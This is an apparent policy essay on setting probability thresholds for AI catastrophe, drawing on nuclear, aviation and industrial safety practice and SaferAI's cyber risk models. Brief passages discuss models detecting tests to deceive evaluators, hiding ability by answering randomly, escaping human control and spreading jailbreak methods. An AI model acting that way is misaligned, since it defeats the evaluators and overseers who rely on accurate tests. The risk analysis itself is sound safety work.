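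One advantage of a limit per release is that it applies to a decision somebody actually makes. Koessler and colleagues think much of the risk could come from a small number of such decisions, like whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. What counts as one release is less clear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) covered only the model's weights, the software that lets the model act as an agent, or the whole deployment. Giving an old model internet access may change its risk without changing its weights, so a limit per release should treat this as a new release.

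User-weeks are a poor unit for deliberate attacks. Ten groups planning attacks are as dangerous among 500 million users as among a billion, but doubling the number of users halves the rate per user-week. (A developer could exploit this by adding harmless users.) Attempted attacks are a better unit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected annual harm from each type of attack as

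attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

A single developer cannot count attackers' attempts, because it sees only the part of their preparation that involves its own model. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments may be better placed than AI companies to survey malicious groups and estimate what they can do.

### Per-use limits and total harm

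A service with 1.2 billion weekly users accumulates a billion user-weeks in less than six days. A limit of one catastrophe per billion user-weeks would therefore allow it 1.2 catastrophes a week, or about 62 a year. The limit still sounds strict because the number is the same as aviation's.

The nuclear benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year is numerically 100,000 times larger than the AI service's limit, yet it allows far fewer accidents. The world has about 440 power reactors. If each had a core damage frequency exactly at the benchmark, we would expect 0.044 core damage events a year, or one in about 23 years. To cause catastrophes no more often than that, the AI service would need a limit of one per 1.4 trillion user-weeks.

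Aviation regulators also use a per-use limit and accept that more flying can mean more accidents. This seems reasonable for passengers. A passenger's risk on a given flight hardly depends on how many other people fly that day, and most of the people at risk chose to be on board. An engineered pandemic would threaten people who had never used the model that helped to cause it, and their risk rises with everybody else's use. For harms like this, a regulator should limit the total per year and derive any per-use limit from it:

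per-use limit = annual limit ÷ expected annual use.

The per-use limit then has to become stricter as use grows.

An annual limit is not enough on its own, because a company with few users can stay under it even if its product is very dangerous. Suppose a start-up has 1,000 weekly users and a rate 10,000 times worse than one in a billion. It would cause about one catastrophe every two years, compared with 62 a year for the large service. If the product became popular, a regulator tracking only the annual total would see the problem after the users had arrived. A regulator could use the per-use rate to catch such a product early and the annual total to limit the overall risk to society.

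### Demand and continuous use in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses different measures depending on how often a system must act. For systems that act only when something goes wrong, and are needed less than once a year, it uses the average probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the system fails when it is needed. For systems that must act more often or all the time, it uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

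*Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains why engineers measure the reliability of different safety systems differently. An emergency shutdown system that has broken unnoticed does no harm until someone needs it, so engineers want to know how likely it is to be broken at that moment. Railway signalling works continuously and its failure can cause an accident directly, so engineers want to know how often it fails.

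They also question why the dividing line is one demand a year. The reason may be partly arithmetical, since the two measures give the same result at one demand per 10,000 hours, or a little over a year, according to the chip manufacturer Analog Devices. At that rate, a system that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands leads to one dangerous event per 10 million hours.

A limit on the probability of failure per demand limits harm only if the number of demands stays the same. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes a drum at a gas plant whose outlet must open whenever the pressure gets too high. The tolerable rate is one failure to open per 10,000 years, and the figures imply that a mechanical backup fails 1% of the time. If the pressure gets too high twice a year, the electronic system may fail on 1 in 200 of those demands,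 since 2 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With 20 demands a year, it may fail on only 1 in 2,000. In both cases, the electronic system is allowed about one dangerous failure per 100 years.

A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons resembles an emergency shutdown system, because it matters only when someone makes such a request. The natural measure is the share of dangerous requests it misses, combined with an estimate of how many it receives. An agent that runs a company's servers is more like railway signalling, which operates continuously, so failures per agent-hour make more sense. Many AI products need both measures, since the same model may have to refuse dangerous requests and also act on its own.

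Analog Devices points out that the rate of hazardous events in industrial equipment can't exceed the rate of dangerous undetected failures in the safety system. This holds if engineers find and repair each fault after the first accident. The same limit doesn't apply to an AI filter, because a single gap can let through thousands of dangerous requests and cause many harmful events before anyone notices.

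### When multiplying a rate by exposure fails

Multiplying an average rate by exposure gives the right expected number of occurrences even when the occurrences are linked. But it does not show how they cluster, and the clustering can matter more than the average.

Copies of one AI model share every flaw in its weights. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent are at work and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful failure in a given year, so the expected number of failures is ten a year. If the failures are independent, they are spread out and the owners can deal with them one at a time. Now suppose a tenth of each copy's failure probability comes from a shared flaw that one trigger, such as a particular date or a malicious message that spreads between agents, sets off in all copies at once. The expected number is still ten a year, but only nine of those are scattered failures. The other one comes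 from a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that all 10,000 copies fail together. Society may be able to absorb ten separate failures but not 10,000 simultaneous ones. Because the average rate is the same in both cases, a regulator would need a separate limit on large joint failures.

Two AI filters can also fail together, just as one flood can disable both of a reactor's diesel generators. If each filter misses 1% of dangerous requests independently, both miss 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each filter's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because the developer built both on the same model, both miss about 1 in 900 (0.001 + 0.009²). Lowering each filter's own miss rate helps little if the remaining misses are mostly shared. Safety engineers have long had methods for this problem. The *PDS Method Handbook 2010 Edition* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, includes a model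 of common-cause failures in redundant systems. AI developers, however, lack the failure records needed to estimate the shared fraction.

With misuse, the rate itself changes once an attacker succeeds. If people make a million attempts to get past a model's safeguards and each has a one in a million chance of working, multiplying gives one expected success. But if the successful attacker posts the method online and 500 people a day use it until the developer fixes the gap ten days later, the safeguards fail about 5,000 times. A better calculation multiplies the number of new methods discovered per year by the number of times each is used before the developer fixes the gap, so the risk estimate includes the speed of the fix. Caputo and colleagues give the discovery of a new method as an example of a change that should lead developers to reassess models they have already released.

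Attackers also choose their attempts, whereas pressure surges are no more likely when a valve is broken. A filter may miss only 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests drawn at random, but an attacker who rephrases the same request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even if the attempts are no better than random. A skilled attacker will do better, because each refusal reveals something about what the filter detects. Attackers can also move to whichever developer has the weakest safeguards, so an average across developers may greatly understate the risk.

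Open weights, which anyone can download, cause a more basic difficulty because the developer can no longer count queries, users or agent-hours, and can't withdraw the model. Anterola and colleagues represent exposure as a multiplier, set at 1 for a model that the public can reach through the developer's servers. Restricted access lowers it, and open weights can raise it above 1 because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. Under their central assumptions for a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, which implies roughly $67 billion a year with public access. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the figures are not forecasts. Their $1 billion is also an annual total, while California's law applies that amount to a single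 incident.

When an open-weight model is released, a regulator should probably count the risk over the model's whole useful life, because the developer can't withdraw it later. If the model adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and remains useful to attackers for five years, releasing it adds a total risk of about 0.5%. A developer that keeps the weights private can withdraw the model after the first year, which would limit the added risk to about 0.1%.

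### Exposure before release and harms that take years

A limit per user-week counts no exposure until a model has users, but a thief can steal the weights before then. Caputo and colleagues therefore want protection against theft in place as soon as developers start pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If weights sit on a company's servers for six months before release and two years after, and the chance of theft is 1% a year, the total chance of theft is about 2.5%, however many people use the model. For theft, the right measure of exposure is the time during which there is something worth stealing, which a limit per developer-year covers.

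Agents can also cause harm during training, testing and internal use, as they did in both July 2026 incidents. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and that outsiders know much less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. A limit on loss of control should therefore apply from when a model can first act on a computer system, not from when customers get access.

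Training runs are an awkward unit of exposure. One run might involve 1,000 agents working for an hour, and another 100,000 agents working for a month. The second involves 72,000 times as many agent-hours, yet each counts as one run. A developer also starts too few large runs for anyone to check a limit of 1 in 10,000 per run by counting failures. A more practical approach would be to limit unauthorised actions per agent-hour in all training, testing and internal use, and to keep the per-run limit for deciding whether to start a run.

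Slow harms need a longer window. Suppose a terrorist group takes two years to get from its first questions to a working biological weapon. A regulator reviewing the model one year after release would find no attacks, even if the model had already made several inevitable. A limit per user-week fits even worse, since the group's work spans about 100 weeks and no single week accounts for the catastrophe. The regulator could instead assign each harm to the year in which the model gave the help, and ask how likely it is that this year's use will *ever* lead to a catastrophe. The outcome might not be known for years, so until then the regulator would have to rely on forecasts and precursors. If the group used models from several developers, the regulator would also have to divide responsibility for the attack among them.

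### Dividing an annual limit among developers

Caputo and colleagues stress that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively, although most discussion concerns what individual companies do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among capabilities, and its hypothetical example limits the risk of a set amount of economic damage to 1% a year. If each of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments used all of its own 1% limit, the chance of at least one such event would be about 15% a year, assuming the risks are independent.

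A regulator could start from the total risk instead. If it wants at most one catastrophe per 100 years from all AI models together, it can distribute 0.01 expected catastrophes a year. It might reserve 0.002 for open models already in circulation and for developers outside its jurisdiction. Eight developers could then have 0.001 each, or one catastrophe per 1,000 years, and a developer with four models in service could allow 0.00025 a year for each. If that developer has 500 million weekly users, its total share is one catastrophe per 26 trillion user-weeks. Dividing each developer's share among its models in service also works better than giving every release a fixed allowance, because a company could get more allowances by splitting one release into several.

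The arithmetic is simple because expected numbers can be added. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuously monitoring AI risk, uses the same addition within a single system, whose total risk budget is the sum of the budgets for datasets, hardware and models. One organisation can move budget between its components when one turns out to be riskier than expected, but competing companies have no reason to transfer budget to one another.

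Every way of dividing the total favours somebody. Equal shares let a start-up with 1,000 users impose as much risk on the world as a company with 500 million. Shares proportional to use protect the largest companies and reward them for growing. An auction would at least put a price on risk, but the winners would be buying permission to endanger people who had no part in the sale. Basing shares on how much good each model does is perhaps fairest, but Caputo and colleagues consider benefits even harder to measure than risks, since many are diffuse and hard to predict.

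I expect the easiest system to run would give equal shares to the developers of the most capable models and a much smaller allowance to everyone else. Even then, a developer could exceed its share without changing anything. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and one of them improves its filters. Attackers who used that model may switch to the other, raising its expected number of attacks. Total risk may have fallen, but the second company is now over its limit. A regulator would have to estimate all developers' risks together and adjust their shares, which requires confidential data from each developer.

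No regulator yet has what it would need to do this. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks tend to assess risks one at a time and often do not explain how to combine them, even within one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there is no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model. Until there is one, each developer's own risk estimate would determine its share of the total.

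## Choosing the number

Someone has to set the annual total before a regulator can divide it among developers. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries had set their limits in three main ways. Regulators inferred the limit from risks people already accept, copied it from another industry, or weighed the costs of an activity against its benefits.

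AI experts have no clear favourite method for choosing the number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts rated statements in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Copying other industries scored an average of 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59, while inferring the limit from everyday risks scored −0.02. Relying on expert opinion scored 0.63, but experts would still need a reason to choose one number over another.

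### Risks that people already accept

When Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considered how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable, it reviewed the risks of common activities such as driving. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compared nuclear power with coal. This method has the advantage of relying on behaviour. Most people have never thought about whether they would accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, but they decide every day whether to drive. The regulator also doesn't have to put a price on a life.

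However, drivers choose to take the risk and they benefit from the trip, unlike many of the people an AI-assisted pandemic would threaten. People also take risks because they don't know about them or can't afford anything safer, so their behaviour doesn't always show that they find the risk acceptable.

People's willingness to drive is also a poor guide to what chance of catastrophe a regulator should accept. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people die on the roads each year in a country of 50 million, which makes 5,000 deaths in thousands of separate crashes. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone in the country, each resident would face the same risk and the expected number of deaths would be the same, but hardly anyone would regard the two as equally acceptable.

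### Limits copied from other industries

Most regulators seem to have copied limits that other industries or countries already used. This may be why so many, including HSE and the International Maritime Organization, use the same figure of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death.

Copying a threshold from another industry is quick. It also treats people consistently, since a person arguably deserves the same protection from a chemical plant as from a ship. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, proposes in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers follow other industries' norms by default and justify any significant departure, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

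The agreement on one in a million is weaker evidence than it looks. If nine of ten regulators copied the other one, their agreement reflects only one judgment. The same number can also mean different things in different industries. Aviation's limit of one in a billion applies to each flight-hour, which SaferAI converts to one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years. A regulator who copied "one in a billion" as an annual limit would make it 8,760 times stricter. The experts in the survey also tended to agree that limits from other industries may not apply to AI (0.82).

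### The British levels and ALARP

Britain uses two limits on a member of the public's yearly risk of death to determine how much an operator must spend on safety. Above 1 in 10,000, the risk is unacceptable and the operator must reduce it whatever the cost. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between the limits, the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle requires the operator to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The principle goes back to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and nuclear, aerospace and maritime bodies elsewhere have adopted similar schemes.

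Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying because of it. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. A new cooling system would halve the risk and so prevent one death over 20 years. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, a £3 million system costs more than the benefit is worth, but not grossly more, so the operator has to install it. The operator could refuse a £100 million system, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject even the £3 million one.

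Koessler and her co-authors point out that a regulator should always consider an activity's benefits when choosing the upper limit. Once the limit exists, a plant's operator can't justify exceeding it by arguing that the plant's electricity is especially valuable.

Critics say that ALARP is vague, because it doesn't define where gross disproportion begins, and that it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. The surveyed experts still supported using it for AI, with a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and ALARP in between (0.90). An operator can apply ALARP only if it knows roughly how much risk each safeguard removes, but the same experts agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which AI capabilities (1.13).

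The British figures also don't carry over well to a technology that can affect everyone. If AI exposed all 8 billion people to a 1 in a million risk of death each year, a level classed as "broadly acceptable", the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 800,000. A limit on individual risk works for a power station because only so many people live near it.

### Accidents that kill many people

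This is one reason to have a separate limit, called a societal risk limit, for events that kill many people at once. Regulators can draw it as a curve that plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people against N. Both axes usually run in powers of ten, so a limit of the form F = k/N^a is a straight line with a downward slope of *a*.

With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the product of deaths and frequency stays constant. A steeper slope means the regulator is averse to large accidents over and above the number of deaths they cause. The Dutch nuclear industry uses a slope of 2. Its limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is 1 in 100,000 per year, divided by N². The following table compares this with a line of slope 1 that starts from the same point:

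| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit with slope 1 | Yearly limit with slope 2 (Dutch) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

Regulators have good reasons to be especially averse to large accidents, which can overwhelm hospitals and destroy the institutions a society needs to recover. But a victim loses just as much in a small accident. A regulator with a steep curve may spend heavily to prevent one death in a disaster while leaving cheaper ways of preventing deaths in small accidents unused, so that more people die overall.

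For AI, a steep curve soon requires frequencies that nobody could demonstrate, such as once in a quadrillion years, which is about 70,000 times the age of the universe. A regulator who is strongly averse to AI catastrophes would probably do better to end the curve at some number of deaths and require specific safeguards against anything worse.

Regulators agree much less about large accidents than about individual risk. Koessler and her co-authors cite a survey by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The higher figure comes from the UK Health and Safety Commission's limits for transporting dangerous substances, under which 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment set the lower one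 for fixed installations and tunnels, where it considers 1 in a billion unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion acceptable. A risk that is just acceptable under the British limits is a thousand times above the level the Swiss office considers unacceptable. Some of the gap may reflect differences in scope, because a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole transport network. But an AI regulator who wants to copy a societal limit can still find precedents for a very wide range of numbers.

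### Weighing costs against benefits

Few regulators seem to have chosen their limits by systematic cost-benefit analysis. In its simplest form, the calculation gives the probability at which a particular safeguard becomes worth its cost. Suppose a loss of size *L* has probability *p*, and a safeguard that costs *C* would remove a share *e* of that risk. The expected loss is *pL* without the safeguard and (1 − *e*)*pL* with it, so the safeguard saves *epL* on average. This exceeds the cost when

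p > C/(eL).

If the safeguard costs $50 million and halves the risk of a $10 billion loss, the threshold is $50 million ÷ (0.5 × $10 billion), or 1%. At a probability of 2%, the safeguard saves $100 million on average, and at 0.5% it saves only $25 million. The probability and the cost have to cover the same period. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, the threshold is 1% a year. If it costs $50 million once and lasts five years, the threshold is 1% over five years, or about 0.2% a year.

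The main advantage of this method is that anyone who disagrees with the 1% has to say which input is wrong. The threshold also changes with the cost of the safeguard. If that cost falls to a tenth, the safeguard is worth using at 0.1%, whereas a threshold based on comparisons with driving or aviation would stay the same. ALARP uses the same inputs but gives more weight to safety. If an operator must accept costs of up to ten times the benefit, the threshold for the original safeguard also falls to 0.1%.

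The formula gives each safeguard its own threshold but doesn't limit the risk that remains afterward. If the probability of the loss is 40%, the $50 million safeguard is easily worth buying, but it still leaves a 20% chance of the loss. To decide whether to release the model at all, the regulator can treat withholding it as a safeguard that removes the whole risk, at the cost of the benefits the world would forgo. The decision then depends mostly on an estimate of those benefits. An analyst who values them at $200 million would withhold the model above a 2% chance of the $10 billion loss, while one who values them at $5 billion would release it at any chance up to 50%.

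Maritime regulators have tried to measure benefits consistently. They took aviation as a model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record, estimated aviation's benefits from company revenue, and calculated how much benefit should accompany each expected death. They then applied this ratio to shipping. If the ratio were one death per $500 million, an AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue could cause 100 expected deaths a year, and its allowance would rise with its sales. Revenue also leaves out much of what people hope to gain from AI. A scientific advance may be worth far more to the public than it earns the company that made it possible.

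People who argue about safeguards are often arguing about benefits without saying so. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a SaferAI post, recounts a typical conversation in which one person objects that a model could lead to more than a million deaths, and the other puts the chance at 5% and calls that acceptable because not building the model is at least as risky. No test of the model's capabilities could resolve this disagreement. The post argues that companies that set capability thresholds have already chosen a percentage they consider acceptable, whether they realise it or not.

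### Irreversible harm and people who never agreed to the risk

Expected losses are a reasonable guide for an insurer that covers thousands of accidents, because good and bad years average out, but they are a much worse guide to a loss that can happen only once and that nobody survives. If a regulator values each life at $10 million, the death of 8 billion people is a loss of $80 quadrillion, and the $50 million safeguard becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 1 in 800 million. If the regulator also counts future generations, the threshold falls further. If it treats the loss as infinite, the threshold is zero and every safeguard is justified at any price, so the formula can't help anyone choose between safeguards.

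The formula also adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A safeguard that costs a company $50 million and prevents $40 million of expected damage fails the test, even if all the damage would fall on people in a country where nobody uses the product. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb may be catastrophic elsewhere. Regulators can build fairness into a limit. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

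Raman and her co-authors, who worked at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, go further and say that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. They say regulators should give guidance on trade-offs only for risks below that level. This is a sensible rule for applying a limit, and it matches how the British upper limit works, but regulators can't use it to decide where intolerable risk begins. Almost any useful technology adds some tiny chance of disaster, and it is hard to see why people should accept that chance except for the benefits.

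Space agencies faced a similar problem when they planned to bring rock samples back from Mars. Nobody knows whether the samples could contain anything alive, or what it would do on Earth. The planners capped the chance of releasing Martian material at one in a million, so they did not have to estimate the harm. An AI regulator could likewise cap the probability that a model escapes its developer's control, without first settling what the model would do next. But one in a million is a convention, and it may be far too strict if the samples are sterile or far too lax if they contain a dangerous microbe.

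### Numbers proposed for AI

The numbers people have suggested for AI measure such different things that it makes little sense to rank them from strict to lax.

SaferAI's framework gives "no more than 10% chance per year" that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure as an example of the format, not as a recommended limit. As a limit, it would be very permissive, since a 10% annual chance comes to 65% over ten years. The example also leaves the severity open, so the same 10% would apply to a wrecked substation and a national blackout. SaferAI accepts such descriptions of severity only as a short-term measure and eventually wants developers to state their tolerance as a probability combined with an amount of harm.

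Raman and her co-authors recommend treating a model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, it provides an "absolute increase in adversary success probability of at least 25%". They chose this level to leave a margin of safety below what they consider a severe increase. But a limit on each stage can allow a much larger relative increase in the success of the whole attack. Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker succeeds at each one half the time, so that 3% of attacks succeed. A model that raises the success rate at every stage to 74% stays just within the limit, but it raises the share of attacks that succeed to 22%.

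The 25% also applies only if somebody attempts an attack. With ten attempts a year, the model in this example would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.3 to 2.2. With one attempt per century, it would hardly change the expected number. Turning the limit into a probability threshold therefore requires an estimate of how often people try. The Berkeley paper says that, ideally, an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood would supplement its thresholds.

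Their other number is 60%. If a model can tell with at least that probability whether it is in a test or in real use, they would treat it as an intolerable risk of deceiving its evaluators, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned (that it has the goals its developers intended). The threshold is only 10 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. It is a capability threshold, because the 60% is the probability of a correct answer, not of harm. The authors call it preliminary and admit that a model could hide its ability by deliberately answering at random.

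Max Tegmark's "Compton constant" often comes up in discussions of thresholds. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines it as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The name refers to an apocryphal story in which the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after he and his colleagues estimated the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000. The constant is only an estimate of risk, so a developer that calculated it would still need to decide how high it may be. It also describes a single attempt at keeping control. If each attempt carried a risk of 3 in 100,000, a thousand independent attempts would carry a combined risk of about 3%.

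Beth Barnes, who heads METR, comes closer to naming a limit. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* quotes her as expecting the world in general to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner is not worth "whole number percentage risks of completely destroying human civilisation". That would put the limit below 1%, though she doesn't say over what period. This is one expert's prediction of public opinion rather than a measurement of it.

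### Splitting a limit across scenarios

The US launch industry's switch from three limits of 30 in a million to a single limit of 100 in a million hardly changed the total risk allowed, but the old rule could reject the safer of two launches. A launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 5 in a million each from toxic release and blast has a total of 60, so it fails the old rule and passes the new one. A launch with 29 in a million from each source has a total of 87 and passes both.

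A combined limit for AI would have the same advantage. A developer that can reduce the risk of cyberattacks more easily than the risk of biological attacks can concentrate on preventing cyberattacks and still meet the limit. However, this works only if the estimates are about equally reliable. A developer might have hundreds of incidents from which to estimate cyber risk but only a few experts' guesses about loss of control. If it lowers its estimate for loss of control, it could allow more cyber risk under the same limit without making anything safer.

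It seems best to combine the two approaches by setting one overall limit and a separate ceiling for each scenario that analysts understand poorly. A regulator that tolerates one catastrophe per 1,000 years might cap loss of control at 0.0002 a year, allow 0.0006 for all misuse, and keep 0.0002 in reserve for scenarios nobody has listed. The surveyed experts also wanted separate limits for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22), and rejected a single limit for all unacceptable risks (−0.67).

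### Who should decide

Choosing a probability threshold means deciding how much a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Technical expertise alone can't answer these questions. AI companies already make these decisions, usually without writing them down. For example, a company that releases a model that raises the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01 percentage points has accepted that risk on everyone's behalf.

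Koessler and her co-authors argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, and better incentives, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies. SaferAI agrees and wants regulators to use democratically legitimate processes. Raman and her co-authors also say the decision can't be left to industry alone, and cite an earlier survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

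The experts Schuett and his co-authors surveyed were firmly against leaving the choice to AI companies (−1.43, the lowest score of all 98 statements). They also tended to oppose leaving it to governments alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). A panel can debate values, but someone has to issue the number, enforce it and answer for it afterwards. A regulator with a duty to consult such a panel could do this without deciding alone.

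The survey is a limited guide. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and 268 of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. The questions may also have implied that thresholds are desirable, as the authors acknowledge, and none was about how much risk is acceptable. Academia was the largest sector among the participants, which may explain why they thought academics and research institutions should have more say (1.43) than the general public (0.66). A public consultation on the same topic drew only 45 participants, all volunteers, so it can't show what the public would tolerate either. One of them objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

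No national regulator has a mandate from all the people a globally available model puts at risk. The surveyed experts wanted internationally harmonised thresholds (1.14). If governments can't agree on a threshold, the limit in the strictest large market may become the global one in practice, as long as developers want to sell there.

Until regulators act, SaferAI wants each developer to publish its own tolerance, so that outsiders have something definite to criticise. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), none of the providers it assessed expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Companies may worry that a published number would look unserious when the underlying estimates are so rough. SaferAI replies that nuclear engineers also started with poor estimates, which improved because producing them compelled experts to publish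 their methods and invite outside scrutiny.

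## Estimating the probability with scenario models

SaferAI has also tried to produce such estimates itself, by splitting the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimating each one, much as the Reactor Safety Study did for core damage. Unlike a reactor's fault tree, an AI risk model also needs an estimate of how much an AI system helps somebody at each step.

### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in which criminals copy the company's files, encrypt the originals and demand payment.

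The analysts begin by listing possible attackers, targets and methods. They keep the combinations that are realistic, have been common in the past and seem likely to benefit from AI. The resulting nine scenarios range from email fraud by amateurs to the theft of a weapons manufacturer's designs by a leading state's cyber unit.

Next, they break each scenario into four factors. These match the ones Anterola and colleagues use, except that SaferAI splits the number of attempts into two:

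expected annual damage = number of groups × attempts per group per year × probability of success × damage per success.

To succeed, the attackers have to complete every step, such as getting into the company's network, gaining an administrator's privileges and copying files, so the probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of the steps. The analysts take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' tactics.

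The third step is to set a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. For the ransomware scenario, the analysts estimate that 10 groups make 200 attempts a year each, that 6.4% of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That makes 128 successful attacks and $102 million in damage a year. As a check, they scaled up these groups' expected ransom income to cover all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments worldwide totaled $813 million in 2024, so the baseline is at least plausible.

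The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The cyber study uses two benchmarks. Cybench contains hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The analysts link each factor to whichever benchmark seems more relevant, so the chance of breaking into a network, for example, is linked to BountyBench.

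In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. Obtaining probability estimates from experts through a structured procedure like this is called expert elicitation. The study used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasoning and then answer again. For every factor and task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so a full set for one benchmark is 50 answers.

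The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The process takes weeks or months, so they covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The last step is to combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results show both the average of the product and how uncertain it is. All the values in one draw come from the same expert, which can change the result considerably. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 10% chance of success and another gives each 50%. The first expert's chance for the whole attack is 0.1% and the second's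 is 12.5%, which average 6.3%. If the analyst averaged their answers step by step instead, each step would have a 30% chance and the whole attack only 2.7%, which is below a 5% limit that the 6.3% estimate exceeds.

The result is an expected amount of damage, which a regulator cannot compare directly with a probability threshold. Expected damage of $102 million a year could come from 128 attacks a year that cost $0.8 million each, or from about one $10 billion disaster a century. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know how likely the harm is to exceed a certain amount. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

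### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The increase was largest for amateurs who send fraudulent emails. Systems that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the expected damage considerably further. No single factor explained the increases. One factor in the ransomware scenario was the number of groups, whose most likely value rose from 10 to 12 with the AI of October 2025, and to about 18 with AI that could solve all the tasks.

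The intervals around these estimates are very wide. The following are the simulated experts' figures for some of the inputs to the ransomware scenario, with the AI of October 2025:

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into the network | 18% | 66% | 93% |
| Chance of running malicious code there | 10% | 61% | 92% |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 18% | 76% | 95% |
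| Number of groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |

If the first three inputs were all at the low end, 0.3% of attempts would get through these steps, compared with 81% if they were all at the high end. Both extremes are unlikely, but even the number of groups, which seems easy to count, varies by a factor of 16.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger. This suggests that the estimates for the other eight scenarios, which rely on simulated experts alone, may be much too low.

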